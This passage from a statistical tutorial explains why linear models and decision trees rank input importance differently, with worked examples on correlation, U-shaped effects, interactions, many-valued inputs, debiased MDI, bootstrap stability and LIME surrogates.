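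In the simulation, the first input's share in the forests also jumped unexpectedly at zero correlation instead of changing smoothly, most visibly when only one input was available at each split. Grömping traced the jump to the way she had generated the data. At exactly zero correlation, the inputs filled a four-dimensional cube with sides parallel to the axes, but at correlations just above or below zero, they filled a rotated cube. When she generated uncorrelated inputs from the rotated cube as well, the jump disappeared.

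Inputs from the rotated cube are uncorrelated but not independent, since the value of one limits the possible values of the others. Linear scores such as standardised coefficients and LMG depend only on variances and covariances, so they are the same for both cubes. The forests gave the first input more importance when the sides of the cube were parallel to the axes, as tree splits are. Zero correlation between inputs therefore does not guarantee the agreement that Scornet proves for independent inputs.

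## When effects are curved or inputs interact

Inputs can be fully independent and still get opposite rankings if one of them has a curved effect. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let

$$y = 3x_1^2 + 0.5x_2.$$

The outcome $y$ is high when $x_1$ is near either end of its range and low in the middle, much as very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous. Although $x_1$ accounts for 91% of the variance of $y$, a linear model ranks it last.

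### A U-shaped effect

When inputs are independent, each input's coefficient is its covariance with the outcome divided by its own variance, which is 1/3 for both inputs here. The covariance of $x_1$ with $y$ is $3\,\mathbb{E}[x_1^3]$, which is zero because the cubes of positive and negative values cancel, so $x_1$ gets a coefficient of 0. The covariance of $x_2$ with $y$ is 0.5 × 1/3, so $x_2$ gets a coefficient of 0.5.

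In a large sample, the tree's MDI scores approach the variance of each input's own effect, by the theorem for independent inputs whose effects add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(3x_1^2) = 9\big(\mathbb{E}[x_1^4] - \mathbb{E}[x_1^2]^2\big) = 9\Big(\frac{1}{5}-\frac{1}{9}\Big) = 0.80, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(0.5x_2) = \frac{0.25}{3} = 0.083.$$

Even a tree with a single split ranks $x_1$ first. Splitting on $x_1$ at a threshold $s$ gives two groups whose mean outcomes differ by $2s$, which lowers the variance by $s^2(1-s^2)$. This reduction is zero for a split in the middle but 0.25 for a split at 0.71 or −0.71. The best split on $x_2$ lowers the variance by only 0.0625. If the tree first splits off the cases above 0.71, its next split on $x_1$ separates those below about −0.65 and adds another 0.36 to $x_1$'s score.

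The linear ranking describes the linear model correctly. Changing $x_1$ doesn't change that model's predictions, so its permutation importance and SHAP values are also zero. But the model explains only 9% of the variance, and someone who wants to know which input carries information about $y$ needs the tree's ranking.

This reversal involves no interaction, since the effect of $x_1$ is the same for every value of $x_2$. A linear model can't represent a U-shape, with or without interactions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) nevertheless attributes disagreement between trees and linear models to interactions and calls the two "representationally equivalent by construction" when effects simply add up.

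### Adding a squared term

An analyst who suspects a curve can add $x_1^2$ to the linear model as a third input. Least squares then recovers the formula, with coefficients of 0 for $x_1$, 3 for $x_1^2$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. Multiplying each coefficient by its input's standard deviation gives 0, 0.89 and 0.29. The squares of the last two are 0.80 and 0.083, the same as the tree's scores.

However, $x_1$ now appears twice in the ranking, first and last. Its two scores also depend on where zero falls on its scale. If someone records the same input as $u = x_1 + 1$, which runs from 0 to 2, the effect $3x_1^2$ becomes $3u^2 - 6u + 3$, and the predictions stay the same.

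| Input recorded as | Plain term, coefficient × SD | Squared term, coefficient × SD | SD of the two terms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| $u$, from 0 to 2 | −3.46 | 3.58 | 0.89 |

The two terms in $u$ are both large because they have a correlation of 0.97 and mostly cancel. Adding up their absolute scores would give 7.04, eight times the combined effect. The last column avoids this problem by showing how much the sum of the two terms varies across cases. Adding the two terms' SHAP values for each case similarly gives $3x_1^2 - 1$, which has a mean absolute value of 0.77, compared with 0.25 for $x_2$.

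MDI already combines terms like this, because it scores all of an input's splits together. MDI+, by Agarwal and colleagues, lets the analyst add columns, such as the input's square, to an input's group and gives the whole group one score.

### Thresholds and saturation

Many effects are straight over part of the range and flat elsewhere. Suppose a patient's response to a drug rises by one point per milligram up to 10 mg and then stays level. A second, independent input has a straight-line effect with a variance of 4. The importance of the dose depends on which doses the study includes, here spread evenly over three different ranges:

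| Doses in the sample | Slope for dose | Variance due to dose, linear model | MDI of dose, deep tree | Variance due to second input, either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 mg | 1 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 4 |
| 0–40 mg | 0.16 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 4 |
| 10–40 mg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Both models rank dose first in the first study. In the second, the linear model ranks it last and the tree still ranks it first. In the third, both rank it last, which is correct for that range because all doses between 10 and 40 mg give the same response. Both rankings therefore depend on the sampled range, but the linear ranking has the extra problem that a single slope averages the steep and flat parts of the curve.

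In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) prove that the best-fitting slopes depend on how the inputs are distributed if and only if the true relationship isn't linear. So if it isn't linear, two studies can use the same inputs, outcome and model and still find different slopes without either being mistaken. A reader can easily check whether the ranges differ when there is only one input, but Buja and colleagues warn that with several, the differences may be almost impossible to trace if the studies report only separate summaries of each input.

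A sudden jump has a similar effect. Suppose a courier adds a fixed surcharge to parcels over 20 kg. If weights are spread evenly and a share $t$ of them is below the threshold, the linear model captures $3t(1-t)$ of the variance that the surcharge causes. This is 75% for weights from 0 to 40 kg, but only 25% for weights from 0 to 22 kg. A tree captures all of this variance with one split in both cases.

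Taking the logarithm of an input can straighten an effect that levels off, and so change the input's place in the linear ranking. No transformation that preserves the order of an input's values can straighten a U-shaped effect, however. In a large sample, taking the logarithm doesn't change the tree's ranking. Scornet notes that any order-preserving transformation leaves the limit of an input's mean decrease in impurity (MDI) unchanged, because the tree can still split the cases into the same groups.

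Curvature also affects rankings by t-statistic. In the U-shaped example the outcome contains no noise, but the coefficient of $x_1$ still varies from sample to sample, because the line fits whichever part of the curve the sample covers most. With 100 cases, Buja and colleagues' formula gives the coefficient a standard error of 0.19, while the usual formula, which treats the curvature as random noise, gives 0.15.

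Buja and colleagues compare the usual standard errors with a version that remains valid in large samples when effects are curved or the noise is uneven. Their data cover homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, with six inputs. The share of industrial buildings has a t-statistic of 2.82 with the usual standard error and ranks second. With the corrected standard error, its t-statistic drops to 1.53 and it ranks fourth, behind median income, although the coefficients are the same.

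### Identical inputs with different scores

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Scornet's Model 5 is the product of several independent inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. With two inputs and no noise it can be written as

$$Y = 4X_1X_2.$$

The inputs have identical roles, and a linear model gives both a coefficient of 2. A single tree can't treat them identically, because it has to start with one of them. Suppose it starts with $X_1$:

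1. The best split is at 0.5. The mean outcome is 0.5 below the threshold and 1.5 above it, so the variance falls by 1/4, which is the score of $X_1$ so far.
2. In the lower half, $X_1$ averages 0.25, so the outcome rises on average by 1 per unit of $X_2$. Splitting on $X_2$ lowers the variance there by 1/16.
3. In the upper half, $X_1$ averages 0.75 and the outcome rises by 3 per unit of $X_2$. The same split lowers the variance by 9/16.
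4. Each half contains half the cases, so $X_2$ scores (1/16 + 9/16)/2 = 5/16.

The second input's 25% lead, mentioned earlier, comes from the interaction. The first split uses the average slope of 2, whose square is 4. The second set of splits uses the separate slopes of 1 and 3, whose squares average 5. MDI has no separate score for interactions, so it assigns the extra credit to whichever input the tree splits on later. Fever's score rose relative to cough's for the same reason. With three inputs multiplied together, a tree that uses a new input at each level gives them scores of 0.25, 0.31 and 0.39, in the order it uses them.

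The second input's advantage depends on how a tie is broken. By Scornet's formula, splitting the lower half on $X_1$ again, at 0.25, also lowers the variance there by 1/16. A tree that does this gives both inputs a score of 0.28. In the proof of Lemma 2, Scornet splits both halves on $X_2$ and compares this tree with its mirror image, which starts with $X_2$. Both trees then continue with the same later splits. They make the same predictions, but the score of $X_1$ differs between them by 1/16 however deep they grow. Averaging over many trees can even out the difference.

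Here the linear ranking is better. It ties the inputs, which play equal roles, and the linear model explains 86% of the variance because most of this product's effect consists of two straight-line effects.

### When both rankings are wrong

The product behaves very differently if the inputs can be negative. Let three independent inputs be uniform between −1 and 1, and let

$$y = x_1x_2 + 0.3x_3.$$

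Raising $x_1$ raises the outcome when $x_2$ is positive and lowers it by just as much when $x_2$ is negative, so the two effects cancel on average. The covariance of $x_1$ with $y$ is $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2]\,\mathbb{E}[x_2] = 0$, and the same holds for $x_2$, so the linear coefficients are 0, 0 and 0.3.

The tree fails for the same reason. Wherever it splits on $x_1$, the cases on both sides have a mean outcome of zero, so the variance doesn't fall. A split on $x_3$ at zero lowers the variance by 0.0225. In each half, the best split on $x_3$ lowers it by another 0.0056, while splits on $x_1$ or $x_2$ still don't lower it.

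| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| MDI, tree with two levels | 0 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Variance that the best possible model loses without the input | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.030 |

The linear model and the shallow tree give identical rankings, with the least useful input first. Together, $x_1$ and $x_2$ account for 79% of the variance, but neither model uses them, so computing other scores from the same two models wouldn't reveal the mistake. Agreement between two explainers is weak evidence that their ranking is correct whenever both methods can miss the same kind of effect. Here, least squares and a tree's first split both depend on how the average outcome changes as one input varies.

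Both models fit poorly, with an R squared of 0.21 for the linear model and 0.20 for the tree. This is a warning, but an analyst with real data could easily attribute the poor fit to noise.

The meaning of a zero score also depends on the kind of model. Under one definition from Raskutti and colleagues, an input is irrelevant for a class of models if the best model in the class predicts no better than the best model in the class that doesn't use the input. By this definition, $x_1$ is highly relevant among models of any shape but irrelevant among linear models, and the two zeros in the table support only the claim about linear models.

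### Deeper trees, forests and product terms

With unlimited data, a greedy tree would keep splitting on $x_3$ forever, because every such split helps a little. In a finite sample, the benefit of these splits soon becomes smaller than the chance differences between groups, and the tree may split on $x_1$ by luck. If it splits $x_1$ at zero, the outcome on one side rises on average by 0.5 per unit of $x_2$. A split on $x_2$ then lowers the variance by 0.0625, nearly three times as much as the first split on $x_3$.

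The ranking from this deeper tree can still be wrong. The lucky split on $x_1$ adds nothing to that input's score, while the splits on $x_2$ add 0.0625 to the score of $x_2$. If later splits divide the remaining 0.049 of the interaction's variance evenly between the two, the final scores are 0.087 for $x_2$, 0.030 for $x_3$ and 0.024 for $x_1$. Averaging over trees that start with $x_1$ and trees that start with $x_2$ would give both inputs a score of 0.056, ahead of $x_3$.

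The more inputs there are, the less likely a tree is to split on a relevant one by chance. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) studies inputs that are −1 or 1 with equal probability. If the outcome is $x_1x_2$, no input is correlated with it until the tree has split on $x_1$ or $x_2$, so until then CART chooses more or less at random. With 1,000 cases, a balanced tree has about ten levels. If there are 100 inputs and each level uses a new one at random, a path from the root to a leaf has only a 19% chance of including either $x_1$ or $x_2$.

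Tan and colleagues also identify which interactions cause this problem. They write the outcome as a sum of products of inputs and check whether the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. This is possible for $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ but not for $x_1x_2$, which adds two inputs at once. When such an ordering exists, the number of cases CART needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, except for special combinations of coefficients. When no such ordering exists, it grows exponentially. A weak effect of one input alone helps only if there are enough data to detect it. In $\alpha x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, halving a small $\alpha$ roughly quadruples the minimum number of cases.

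The negative result also covers random forests, and simulations by Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, show how large the loss can be. In one of them, six independent inputs each range evenly from 0 to 1. Four of them add their own values to the outcome, which also contains random noise. The other two, $X_1$ and $X_2$, affect the outcome only through the interaction $10(X_1 - 0.5)(X_2 - 0.5)$, which accounts for 68% of the variance apart from noise. With 500 cases, predicting the average every time gives a mean squared error of 1.03, measured against the true function without noise. A random forest reduces this to 0.51, and Interaction Forests, a variant that can split on two inputs at once, reduce it to 0.15. Even with a million cases, the ordinary forest had a larger error than the variant with 5,000. Making only one random input available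 at each split forces the forest to use $X_1$ and $X_2$ sometimes, but here it worked less well than making all six available. Blum and colleagues measured prediction error, not importance, but importance scores from a forest can't reflect an interaction that the forest hasn't learned.

Trees can represent such interactions well, so the problem is the search for splits. *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) points out that the yes-or-no version of this interaction is a tree with two levels, but CART fails to find it. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) uses the same kind of data to show that a greedy tree can split first on a pure noise input, while a method that plans two levels ahead finds the right pair. Planning two levels ahead would also work in the example with $x_3$, because splitting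 on $x_1$ and then $x_2$ lowers the variance by 0.0625 in total, while splitting on $x_3$ twice lowers it by 0.028.

*Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes a form of planning that takes less computation. The method tries each possible first split, grows a greedy tree below it and keeps the best result. The paper constructs data on which this method is almost always right and an ordinary greedy tree does barely better than guessing.

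A linear model needs a product term to capture an interaction. If $x_1x_2$ is added as a fourth input, it has a coefficient of 1 and an explained variance of 0.111, so it ranks first and $x_3$ second. But the analyst has to know which product to add, and 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs.

In a model with product terms, the coefficients for single inputs also depend on where the inputs' zero points are. The function $x_1x_2$ has no separate term for either input, but adding 1 to both inputs before fitting gives each a coefficient of −1. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) therefore recommends moving everything that one input can explain alone out of the product term before interpreting it. For two genetic markers that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, the product looks like a pure interaction, but after this step it contains an effect of 0.5 for each marker alone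 and an interaction that adds or subtracts only 0.25. The paper uses this method to reinterpret an earlier study, which concluded that random forests are bad at learning interactions. The study's simulated interactions were equally strong after purification, and the forests were better at finding those whose inputs also had strong effects of their own.

The range of the data determines how much of a product shows up as effects of single inputs. If the inputs in $y = x_1x_2 + 0.3x_3$ ran from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, the linear coefficients would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, and $x_3$ would rank last instead of first.

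## Errors that come from growing the tree and from small samples

Some ranking reversals come from the fitting procedure or from chance in a small sample, and a better procedure or more data can remove them. Reversals caused by correlated inputs, curved effects or interactions can occur no matter how many cases there are.

### Why inputs with many values win by chance

Suppose the outcome is pure noise, like coin flips, and a tree looks for its first split. There is only one way to split the cases on an input with two categories, but there are $2^{k-1}-1$ ways with $k$ unordered categories, which is 7 for four categories and 524,287 for twenty. The tree keeps the best split, and the best of many useless splits looks better than a single useless split. With 120 cases, splitting on a useless two-category input lowers the variance by 1/120 on average, or 0.8%. Splitting on an equally useless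 twenty-category input lowers it by about 10%, because only about six cases fall in each category, so the category averages vary widely and the tree can put the highest ones on one side.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 cases with one continuous input, four inputs with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories, and a yes-or-no outcome unrelated to any of them. Over 1,000 repetitions, a random forest's MDI strongly favoured the continuous input and those with many categories. They then made the two-category input informative, with a 30% chance of a "yes" in one category and 70% in the other. Its average MDI rose only slightly and did not stand out, because once a tree had split on it, every later split added to the MDI of the other inputs.

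Permutation importance was less biased. It averaged about zero for every useless input, but it varied most from run to run for the useless input with twenty categories, so that input could rank first by chance. When the informative input had a weaker effect (40% against 60%), it ranked first in only 41% of runs. Strobl and colleagues also found that sampling with replacement is a second source of bias, because the duplicate cases exaggerate chance associations, especially for inputs with many categories. Drawing 63.2% of the cases without replacement avoids this.

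More data doesn't remove the preference for continuous inputs. *Just add noise* proves that when every input is useless, the probability that the first split uses a continuous input instead of a categorical one approaches 1 as the sample grows. This happens because the number of possible thresholds grows with the sample, while the number of categories doesn't.

The problem is common among importance scores. *Variable Importance Scores* tested 12 methods on 1,000 simulated datasets of 400 cases, with outcomes unrelated to the inputs. Eight of the methods gave some types of input higher average scores than others. Rpart and a gradient boosting program scored inputs with ten categories too high. The lasso was also biased, scoring one yes-or-no input too high and another too low.

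Least squares doesn't favor numerical inputs with many distinct values, because each input gets one slope however many values it has. But an input with twenty categories needs 19 coefficients, and with 120 cases these explain on average 19/119 = 16% of the variance in an output that is pure noise. The usual F-test adjusts for the number of coefficients, but a ranking by share of R squared doesn't.

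### Larger leaves and held-out cases

A split can never raise the impurity of the training data, so useless splits add to the importance scores and their contributions never cancel out. The total score of a fully grown tree therefore includes all the noise. If the noise has three times the variance of the signal, three quarters of the total score comes from fitting noise.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, show how this depends on the size of the tree. If the irrelevant inputs are independent of each other and of the relevant ones, their total MDI is on average at most

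$$C\,\frac{d \log(np)}{m},$$

where $d$ is the tree's depth, $m$ the smallest number of cases in a leaf, $n$ the number of cases, $p$ the number of inputs and $C$ a constant. The simplest repair is therefore to require larger leaves. Li and colleagues expect the bias to be very small if $m$ is above about $\sqrt{n}$. For a balanced tree on 1,024 cases, this means leaves of 32 cases, or using only the first five of ten levels. This takes no extra computing time, but a weak real effect may never get a split.

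Another fix is to score the splits on cases that the tree didn't use. In a forest, each tree's random sample leaves out about a third of the cases, called out-of-bag cases. But simply recomputing the fall in impurity on them doesn't work. Suppose half the flats are on high floors and, by chance, these cost €20 more than the others in the training data. The split lowers the variance by 20²/4 = 100. Among the out-of-bag flats, those on high floors cost €6 less. The recomputed fall is 6²/4 = 9, which is still positive because squaring removes the sign of the difference.

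Li and colleagues' score, MDI-oob, keeps the direction of a split's effect. They prove that ordinary MDI equals the outcome times the input's contribution to the prediction, averaged over the training cases. MDI-oob takes this average over held-out cases instead. The floor split adds €10 to the prediction for high floors and subtracts €10 for low ones, so the average is 5 × 20 = 100 on the training flats and 5 × (−6) = −30 on the held-out flats. Over many useless splits, the positive and negative held-out results cancel.

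A test of the score used 1,000 simulated cases with 50 inputs, each of which had between 2 and 51 distinct values. Five of the ten inputs with the fewest values affected a yes-or-no outcome. The table shows how often a relevant input ranked above an irrelevant one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score | Leaves of any size | Leaves of at least 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| MDI | 0.12 | 0.63 |
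| Fall in impurity recomputed on held-out cases | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 |

With deep trees, MDI ranked the relevant input below the irrelevant one 88% of the time. Computing MDI-oob took about 3.8 seconds per run, while building a forest in scikit-learn took 1.4 seconds.

TreeSHAP's low figures are not necessarily errors, because a high SHAP value for a useless input can accurately reflect an overfitted forest. For analysts who want to know which inputs matter to the outcome rather than to the forest, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes a pessimistic SHAP score that penalises inputs whose importance is unstable. The penalty lowers the scores of useless many-valued inputs, but the paper doesn't claim that it removes all of the bias.

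### Giving every input the same chance

Conditional inference trees address the problem at the split itself. Instead of searching all inputs and thresholds together, they choose the input before looking for a threshold:

1. Test each input's association with the outcome, for example by shuffling the outcomes many times and counting how often the association is at least as strong as the real one.
2. Take the input with the strongest evidence, or stop if no input passes a threshold that allows for the number of tests.
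3. Search for the best threshold on that input only.

An input with many values gets no advantage in the first step, because it has just as many chances to match the shuffled outcomes as the real ones. In Strobl and colleagues' weaker-effect simulation, a forest of such trees, grown on samples drawn without replacement, ranked the informative input first in 73% of runs instead of 41%. These trees take more computing time, but stopping the tests early reduces it. In *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026) found that fitting took 4.0 to 8.4 times as long without early stopping, while the accuracy of models using the top-ranked inputs changed by at most 0.011. Their forests ranked fourth of 17 methods at choosing inputs for classification on 22 datasets.

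A faster approach trains the forest with a shuffled copy of every input and subtracts each copy's MDI from the original's. The copy has the same number of values but no connection to the outcome, so its score estimates the bias. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) introduced a version that is almost as fast as ordinary MDI. *Variable Importance Scores* found this version unbiased but warned that a single shuffle adds randomness, so the analyst should average over repeated runs.

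*Just add noise* changes only the data, adding a tiny random number to each categorical value so that a column of zeros and ones becomes distinct numbers close to 0 or 1. The tree can then keep splitting within a category, and the credit for fitting noise is spread more evenly across the inputs. Prediction error hardly changed on 51 datasets. The paper then ranked 425 inputs for predicting whether 306 bladder cancer patients would survive 18 months. Cancer stage, which doctors know to be informative, had a median rank of 36 in ordinary forests and 1 after noise was added. Its median rank was 40.5 in conditional inference forests, so testing before splitting doesn't always solve the problem.

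### Near-ties at the first split

A small sample can also produce an arbitrary ranking when no input has an unfair advantage. Suppose 100 patients take two tests for an illness:

| Test A | Test B | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 36 |
| Positive | Negative | 10 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 10 | 4 |
| Negative | Negative | 40 | 4 |

Splitting on test A lowers the Gini index by 0.218 and splitting on test B lowers it by 0.192, so the tree starts with A. The later splits on B lower it by only 0.040 in total, so A appears more than five times as important as B. Correcting two diagnoses, one from ill to well in the second row and one from well to ill in the third, makes the tree start with B and swaps the two scores.

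Least squares gives the tests coefficients of 0.45 and 0.35, which also swap after the correction. But the coefficients show that the tests are nearly equal in importance both before and after it, while the tree's scores suggest each time that one test is clearly more important. Scornet notes that changing a single case can alter the structure of an entire tree.

As with cough and fever, averaging many trees makes the scores less extreme, but it leaves no single tree to read. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the trees share, such as the one toward inputs with many values, and every tree in the forest is still built from the same 100 patients.

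### Uncertainty and shrinkage in linear models

In a linear model, correlation between two inputs makes it harder to tell which has the larger coefficient. If the inputs have the same spread and the noise has constant variance, a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ and that of their difference by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The two tests have a correlation of 0.6, so these factors are 1.25 and 1.58. Their coefficients differ by 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.22 when the formula allows the noise variance to vary, so we can't tell from the data which test matters more.

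Penalties also introduce systematic error. The lasso, for example, is biased against rare yes-or-no inputs. Suppose a balcony and a roof terrace each add €200 to the rent, but half the flats have a balcony and only one in twenty has a terrace. By Larsson and Wallin's formula for uncorrelated, standardised inputs, a lasso penalty that cuts the balcony's coefficient to €120 cuts the terrace's to €16. Ridge regression on the same inputs shrinks both coefficients by the same proportion, so they stay equal. The elastic net combines the two penalties. Larsson and Wallin show that no scaling in the family they study removes its bias, but adjusting the penalty for each input does.

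### Refitting on resampled data

The bootstrap shows how much a ranking depends on which cases are in the sample. The analyst draws cases from the sample with replacement until there are as many as in the original, refits the model, records the ranking, and repeats this several hundred times. The share of resamples in which input A ranks above input B measures how well the data distinguish the two. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) uses this share, computed from 100 resamples, to compare neighbouring ranks.

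The two tests give the same result for 80 patients, so only the other 20 help show which is better. A is right for 11 of them (5 ill patients with only A positive and 6 well patients with only B positive) and B is right for 9. A ranks first in roughly two thirds of resamples, which is about as convincing as 11 heads in 20 tosses as evidence that a coin is biased. If A were right for 15 and B for 5, A would rank first in about 99% of resamples. The linear model's ranking changes in nearly the same resamples as the tree's. If two models disagree about inputs whose order changes this easily, the disagreement may be due to chance alone.

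Some analysts instead divide the data repeatedly into training and test sets. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for importance scores, warns that ordinary confidence intervals are then too narrow because the divisions share many cases. It offers a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which replaces the factor $1/R$ in the variance of an average over $R$ divisions with $1/R + n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$. With 100 divisions and a third of the cases held out, the correction makes the interval about seven times wider.

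*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) used such divisions to compare importance rankings from many methods, including the lasso, ridge regression, decision trees and forests. The rankings were often unstable, and notably less stable than the predictions. More accurate models did not have more stable rankings, so a ranking's stability needs checking even when the model fits well.

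Resampling doesn't reveal bias, because a useless input with many values can rank high every time. Repeatedly shuffling the outcomes and refitting can reveal it, because an unbiased method should then give all inputs the same average score. *Variable Importance Scores* did this 1,000 times with data on 31,461 COVID-19 patients, and only three of the ten methods it could check this way passed.

### Testing the order of the top inputs

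Goldwasser and Hooker offer a formal test for how many of the top ranks are reliable. It starts with the highest-scoring input and compares it with every input below it, allowing for the fact that the data picked the winner. If all the p-values are below a chosen level, such as 0.05, the first rank is verified and the test moves on to the second. It stops at the first rank that fails. When the closest rival is the runner-up, the comparison usually reduces to an ordinary two-sided test of

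$$z = \frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}},$$

where $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the two scores and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard errors.

Suppose four inputs have scores of 5.2, 4.0, 2.0 and 1.8, with standard errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Comparing the first input with the second gives $z$ = 1.2/0.5 = 2.4 and a p-value of 0.016, and comparing the second with the third gives $z$ = 4. Comparing the third with the fourth gives only $z$ = 0.47, so the test verifies the first two ranks but does not establish the order of the last two. A second version tests whether the top $K$ inputs are the right set, regardless of their order.

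The tests assume that the scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. Goldwasser and Hooker checked them on SHAP values for neural networks trained on five datasets, and the error rate never exceeded the chosen level. In more than a quarter of the cases from a German credit dataset, the test at the 0.05 level could not verify even the top input. More samples can settle a close comparison, but halving the gap between two scores roughly quadruples the number needed.

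The model stayed the same in these experiments, and the uncertainty came from estimating SHAP values by random sampling. A verified ranking therefore holds for that model. To find out whether another sample of cases would give the same ranking, the analyst still has to refit the model on resampled data.

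## Linear and tree surrogates of another model

Suppose the letting agency prices flats with the small decision tree from the first example but keeps the tree secret. A tenants' group can ask for the price of any flat and wants to know which input matters more. It fits a line to the tree's prices for the six flats and gets

price = 567.5 + 7.875 × area − 50 × distance.

Area ranks first by the linear surrogate's standardised coefficients, as it does by the tree's MDI, and the surrogate explains 82% of the variance in the tree's prices. It still misdescribes the tree in places. For example, it prices a 100 m² flat €228 higher than a 71 m² flat at the same distance, but the tree gives both the same price.

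A surrogate imitates a fixed function, so the group can check it by asking the agency for more prices. These prices contain no noise and the group can request as many as it likes, so it can avoid most errors caused by small samples. The remaining errors come from the choice of flats and from the surrogate's shape, since a line can't follow bends or jumps in the function and a shallow tree can only approximate a steady slope with a few steps.

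### LIME step by step

Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, break LIME into separate parts that an analyst can replace. For tabular data, the default version works like this:

1. Divide each numerical input into bins, such as below 2, from 2 to 7, and above 7.
2. Perturb the case by drawing bins at random, then draw a number within each bin.
3. Query the model on each of these artificial cases and record its predicted probability for one class.
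4. Recode every input as 1 if the artificial case is in the same bin as the original case, and 0 if not.
5. Weight each artificial case by its closeness to the original.
6. Use the lasso to pick a few inputs, and fit a linear regression on those.
7. Read off the coefficients as importance scores.

A coefficient therefore compares being in the original case's bin with being outside it. The random draw within each bin is one reason two runs on the same case can give different scores. Sokol and colleagues avoid this draw by sampling the original values before assigning bins.

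In the notation of Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, the weight of an artificial case $x'$ is

$$\pi(x', x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $x$ is the original case and $\sigma$ the kernel width. The surrogate $g$ minimises the weighted squared difference from the model $f$, plus a penalty for complexity.

To use a tree surrogate instead, the analyst perturbs the case, queries the model and weights the perturbed cases as before, then grows a shallow regression tree on them. Growing the tree sets the thresholds, so the inputs don't need bins. The analyst can read the rules on the path to the case's leaf, and compute MDI or SHAP values if a ranking is needed.

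### The two moons

Sokol and colleagues compare the two surrogates on a dataset of 1,000 points that form two interlocking crescents, one red and one blue. They use each surrogate to explain a random forest's predicted probability of blue at a point where the boundary between the colours is complicated.

The linear surrogate, fitted without bins, gives horizontal position a coefficient of −1.10 and vertical position a coefficient of 0.69, so horizontal position ranks first. With a cut-off of 0.5, this surrogate puts part of the red crescent on the blue side. The tree surrogate instead uses rules that classify a point as blue if its horizontal position is at most 0.265 or its vertical position is above 0.609. A point is classified as red if its vertical position is at most 0.609 and its horizontal position is between 0.295 and 0.528.

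By these rules, horizontal position has no effect for points above 0.609, whereas the linear surrogate applies −1.10 at every height. The tree follows the forest more closely here, but its rules don't rank the inputs. The linear surrogate does rank them, but Sokol and colleagues warn that its two numbers have no particular meaning because the inputs weren't binned. They recommend linear coefficients as importance scores only if the inputs share a scale and are reasonably independent.

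*FAT Forensics* (2019), which describes the software used for this example, makes the same comparison and also prefers the tree. But Sokol and colleagues chose the point to show the difference, so the example can't show how often a tree does better.

### How the settings change the ranking

Imagine a courier whose pricing model adds €10 for parcels above a weight limit and €5.50 for each standard deviation of distance. A customer's parcel is 0.4 standard deviations below the limit. Suppose the weighted artificial cases follow a normal distribution around this parcel, with weight and distance independent. In a large sample, the surrogates then give these scores:

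| Spread of the cases | Weight, linear coefficient | Distance, linear coefficient | Weight, MDI of two-level tree | Distance, MDI of two-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 5.50 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 6.05 | 5.50 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 3.68 | 5.50 | 22.6 | 19.3 |

In the narrowest neighbourhood, almost no parcel crosses the limit, so both surrogates rank distance first. In the middle one, about a sixth of the parcels cross it, and both rank weight first. In the widest, the linear surrogate ranks distance first because it spreads the €10 jump over a long range of weights, while the tree ranks weight first because it captures the whole jump with one split. Adding a third level of splits raises distance's MDI to 26.7, and the tree then ranks distance first too.

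The model's prices are the same in every row. The first row is the right one for someone who might add a few grams to the parcel, but a wider neighbourhood is better for someone who might add another item. A report of a local ranking therefore needs to state the neighbourhood.

Bins can also reverse a ranking. In this example, a linear surrogate explains the U-shaped function $3x_1^2 + 0.5x_2$ at the point where both inputs equal 0.9. Both inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and all artificial cases have equal weight. Without bins, the coefficients are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, as before. Two equal bins per input give the same coefficients, with $x_1$ still at 0 because the function's average is the same on both sides of $x_1 = 0$. With four equal bins, $x_2$ stays at 0.5 but $x_1$ rises to 1.0, because the function averages 1.75 in the top quarter of $x_1$'s range and 0.75 elsewhere.

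### Measuring fidelity

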